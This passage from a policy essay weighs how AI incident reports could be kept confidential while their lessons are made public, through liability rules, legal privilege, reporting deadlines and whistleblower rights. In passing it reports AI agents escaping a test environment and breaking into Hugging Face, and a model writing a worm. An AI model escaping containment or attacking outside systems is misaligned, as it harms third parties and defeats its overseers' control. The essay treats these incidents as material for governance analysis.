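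Accascina worries that developers outside the network that receives the warnings would keep making mistakes the members already understood, and that those mistakes could eventually harm the members too. This could be a problem for SAFE, the industry's proposed reporting exchange. Cybersecurity Dive reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belongs to the alliance that drafted it.

Researchers would lose the chance to question a company's account. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) list questions that the first reports of the Hugging Face breach left open: how hard it was to escape the test environment, whether the instructions had pushed the agents toward hacking, and whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents before. Many such questions came from academics, online skeptics, and employees of OpenAI and its competitors. OpenAI's technical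 report later showed that the company had seen similar incidents before.

A custodian could let researchers read confidential findings if they signed a nondisclosure agreement. But a researcher who signed might have trouble publishing her own work on the same flaw, because the developer could accuse her of using what she had read.

Outsiders also find flaws, often without legal protection. Longpre and Appel write that many of them report nothing, or tell only one of the affected developers. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* estimates that reporting a flaw to a dozen organizations could take a day or more of filling out forms. A law that protected only developers' reports would not help outsiders, who have less reason than developers to keep flaws quiet.

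### Legislators and courts

Lawmakers need examples to write definitions that work. California's reporting law misses a break-in that injures nobody, and lawmakers could see this gap only because Hugging Face and OpenAI had published what happened in such a case. Arnold and Llerena criticize state laws that restrict sharing companies' internal risk assessments, saying these are much less useful "locked away in a state agency in Illinois".

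Federal testing of new models has the same problem. Tucker (2026) wrote in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that the process could influence how companies develop and use AI. Yet the White House still had not published the testing framework a month after finalizing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Voters can't judge whether voluntary testing is strict enough if they don't know what the companies agreed to.

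Courts could lose evidence in individual cases and, over time, the chance to work out what counts as reasonable care. California would also have a harder time enforcing its AI law. According to METR, a large developer's published safety commitments are legally binding there. But the state may never bring a case if the only proof of a broken commitment is in a confidential file.

Lawsuits don't reliably tell the public what happened either. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) argues that most cases end in settlements drafted by lawyers rather than in expert investigations into what went wrong. A custodian that published its findings could teach other developers more than a settlement would.

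### When publication is the danger

A developer whose model wrote a worm could also help attackers by publishing the code, or the instructions that produced it, before other companies have repaired their software. Longpre and Appel warn that this risk is greater for flaws that many systems share.

Delaying disclosure until the developer repairs the model does not always work. If anybody can download the model that wrote the worm, its developer can't recall the copies. The delay would still give other companies time to repair the software that the worm attacks.

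Even a bare announcement that a model can write a worm shows criminals that it is worth trying. This is a reason to delay the announcement briefly, but a weak reason to keep the result secret permanently, because criminals with similar models may find out for themselves, while the public would not know to demand better defenses.

A company could also exaggerate the danger to avoid embarrassment. Accascina accepts that some reasons to withhold information are legitimate, but warns that reputational damage and commercial inconvenience "should not quietly become equivalent to public safety". Publishing the worm's code would be hazardous, but disclosing that the developer knew about the worm in April and released the model in June would mostly embarrass the company.

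### Who should get protection, and for what?

#### Limited liability

Kolt and colleagues' safe harbor would protect companies that take part in a reporting system. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests similar protection, or "good faith" credit with regulators, for companies that disclose near misses.

OpenAI has supported a different bargain, Illinois bill SB 3444. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), the bill would limit lawsuits over disasters such as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. To qualify, a developer must not have acted intentionally or recklessly, and must have published safety and transparency reports. The bill would therefore reward developers for publishing reports in general, which is easier than admitting a particular mistake.

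The strongest objection is that victims would go uncompensated so that companies would be candid. If the shipping company lost its right to sue, it would bear the cost of the break-in so that other developers could learn from it. This objection is weaker for near misses, since nobody has yet been hurt. But a near miss can later become important evidence that a developer knew of a danger, as the April report on the worm could. Protection for near misses should therefore shield the developer from a fine for the event itself, but still let a later victim prove that the developer had been warned.

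#### A duty to report, with investigators

Arnold and Llerena, of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), want mandatory reporting and officials with the power to investigate. They argue that when reporting is voluntary, companies that offer information face more scrutiny than those that cooperate less. Officials also may not know which details they need until after a serious event, so a fixed form won't be enough. At an event LawAI co-hosted, Arnold said that voluntary reports "have proven insufficient" (LawAI, 2026).

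The strongest objection is that requiring companies to report the risks they know about can discourage them from looking for more. Arnold and Llerena acknowledge that if a company must report only what its risk assessments reveal, and no law sets a minimum for those assessments, it has a reason to skip them or do them badly. They would therefore set minimum requirements for the assessments and let companies combine and anonymize some reports, so that they aren't punished for finding problems.

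A supporter of a federal incident database proposed a compromise in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*. Companies would have to report the most serious events, such as deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure, but could choose whether to report near misses and operational failures. This would limit trivial reports, but OpenAI could probably have classified the attack on Hugging Face as an event it didn't have to report.

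#### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) compares this to the rule in many places that a tiger's owner is responsible for anyone it hurts. In its summary of a model bill for states, the Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that "Victims can't prove what they can't see." The bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), would apply strict liability to the most powerful models when they cause catastrophic harm.

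Strict liability would make a safety privilege much less costly to victims. In the earlier invented calculation, privilege cost the plaintiff an expected $15 million because the plaintiff had to prove that the developer was careless. Under strict liability, the plaintiff would only have to prove that the agent caused the damage, which it could do with the logs. The engineer could speak in confidence without weakening the victim's case. But this bill would not help the shipping company, because its loss is far from catastrophic.

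Ramakrishnan (2026) gives the best reply, arguing that after-the-fact liability alone is inadequate because society relies heavily on AI developers to discover the risks of their own models. Liability can also be counterproductive, since a developer that fears being held liable for a risk may prefer not to look for it. Ramakrishnan would have government or credibly neutral experts make sure, in advance, that developers investigate risks properly. Kahn adds that strict liability might not work and could curtail open-source AI.

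Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law if they see AI as socially useful. But victims may not always need it. Anat Lior, another law professor, said that if a driverless car runs a red light, a court may infer fault without examining its software. A court might likewise infer carelessness when an AI agent gets out of a test meant to contain it. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) defends the use of liability law against a proposed federal moratorium on state AI rules.

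#### Confidential reports, public lessons

Accascina proposes a default of "reports confidential, lessons public". Any exception would have to be narrow, documented, open to review and limited in time. The company could correct errors and point out concrete risks, but it would not be the only one to decide whether publication was safe.

Flores replied that a body that depends on AI companies to volunteer evidence lacks the leverage that radar gives aviation authorities. Accascina called this a "very good point" and answered that SAFE would at least offer a common record where none exists. But a company could still leave an incident out of it. The public also can't tell from an anonymous lesson who ignored it. For example, if the custodian recommends that tests stop automatically when an agent contacts an unapproved address, the public needs to know which developers have made the change.

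### Could a company hide damaging facts in the protected channel?

Companies have already used legal privilege to keep findings about cyberattacks out of court. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) found that lawyers lead the response to cyberattacks partly because they are thought to be able to keep the resulting information confidential. According to the FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, lawyers told the researchers that they tried to prevent risk assessments that showed glaring weaknesses, for example with red labels. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that companies hide forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence, so nobody else learns from them.

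An AI company could try to keep its ordinary records secret by putting them in the custodian's file. To prevent this, the law should protect only what people say or write for the custodian in response to its inquiry, and leave anything the company would have written anyway open to disclosure.

American judges have applied a similar test to cyberattacks. After hackers attacked the law firm Clark Hill, its outside lawyers hired a security company to write a report, and the firm argued that the report was privileged. Baker McKenzie's *Protecting Privilege Over Forensic Incident Reports in Data Breach Cases* (2021) explains that the court refused to treat the report as protected legal work. The court reasoned that any organization that handles sensitive information needs to investigate a breach, whether or not anybody sues.

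An AI company would similarly need to investigate an escaped agent even if no custodian existed. If the judge's reasoning in the Clark Hill case also applied to AI, most of the company's own analysis would stay open to disclosure, and the company would again have a reason to avoid writing anything candid. The law should therefore require a basic factual report for the accountability track, covering what the agent did, who saw which alert, and what they decided. The privilege would cover the further explanation people gave the custodian. The company would have to answer a regulator's factual questions even if someone had already told the custodian the same facts in confidence.

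Three kinds of evasion would still be hard to police:

- A manager can give an instruction aloud, confess it to the custodian, and then tell the regulator that he does not remember.
- A company can keep its factual report vague and save the useful details for the custodian.
- An engineer can mix facts with opinions. Greenberg Traurig's *Privilege Under Pressure* notes that attorney-client privilege does not protect the underlying facts, but that communications often contain both.

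The custodian could help with the second problem because it would see both accounts. If the factual report left out something important, the custodian could order the company to add it from its own records. This would not recover the manager's spoken instruction unless someone else had heard it and was willing to say so on the record.

### What would each safeguard cost?

| Safeguard | Loss it reduces | Candor it may cost |
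|---|---|---|
| Public findings with protected statements | Users, rival developers and researchers learn what went wrong. | A witness may leave out a detail that would identify her. |
| Fixed publication dates | People at risk do not have to wait indefinitely. | Investigators may run out of time to persuade a reluctant witness. |
| Independent review of redactions | Researchers and courts get facts that are only embarrassing. | Companies may give the custodian fewer trade secrets. |
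| Direct notice to victims | People harmed can protect themselves and make claims. | Companies may search less thoroughly for victims who could sue. |
| Access for legislators | Lawmakers can see gaps in the law. | Witnesses may fear leaks to the press. |
| Published counts | The public can see how often incidents happen. | Companies may classify doubtful events as harmless. |
| Whistleblower rights | Regulators and courts hear what a company leaves out. | Colleagues may speak less freely to one another. |
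| Loss of protection for concealment | Victims and courts get evidence that somebody tried to hide. | An honest witness may fear that her mistake will look like a lie. |
| Expiry unless renewed | The public is not stuck with a system that fails. | A witness may doubt that the promise will last. |

Notifying victims directly would probably do the most good with the least loss of candor, because it tells them what the agent did without revealing what any witness said. After Anthropic reported the visa applications, the White House task force demanded "immediate and full transparency to the entities involved and the public", according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). SAFE's draft would require organizations to tell customers within 72 hours about a credible exposure of their data, so the people on the shipping company's list would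 hear about it too. The notice should go to a security team or a named person rather than a general inbox like Australia's.

Publication deadlines need firm limits on exceptions. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes a draft under which members would report to SAFE in confidence within four business days, publish preliminary facts within 30 days and give an update on repairs within 90. But Cybersecurity Dive reports that the 30-day deadline is "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", so a company facing a lawsuit could claim a legal constraint for years. Accascina's conditions for exceptions would help, because a company that wanted a delay would have to give its reasons to an outside reviewer and accept a new date.

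The same reviewer could check redactions. The reviewer would need enough technical knowledge to recognize when a passage would help somebody build a worm, but should have no power to release a witness's confidential statement. The published version could mark each redaction and give a general reason for it, so that readers would know whether an attack method or a trade secret had been removed.

Legislators need to hear about serious dangers before the next annual summary, but they rarely need an engineer's name or exact words. Collab365's *US lawmaker proposes mandatory reporting for serious AI safety failures* describes a draft bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran that would require developers to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities and incidents within seven days. In the most serious cases, the department would then alert Congress within 48 hours. The bill would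 cover both the worm and the break-in, though the draft does not yet specify penalties.

Publishing counts would do witnesses almost no harm, but how much the public learns from them depends on the categories. To protect privacy, Pustozerova and colleagues suggest replacing narrative text with categories broad enough that each contains several reports. However, a broad category such as "unauthorized access" could count a blocked connection and the attack on Hugging Face as the same kind of event. The custodian should count events by severity and by company, and publish how many tests each company ran. Independent incident databases could then help check the totals.

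Whistleblower rights should let the engineer take the same facts to a regulator or the attorney general if she thinks the confidential process has failed. The promise of confidentiality would bind only the custodian. Some managers would speak less freely in front of her, but they might also be more careful about what they told her to do.

Whoever conceals information should bear the penalty. If a manager loses protection because he deleted logs, the company's analysis should lose it too, but an engineer who told the truth should keep hers. Otherwise the manager's misconduct could expose her statement. Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers could also pay a bond when they join a reporting system and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith.

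An expiry date would force Congress to review whether the privilege had produced information that led to repairs. Expiry should end only the power to make new promises, so statements already given would stay protected.
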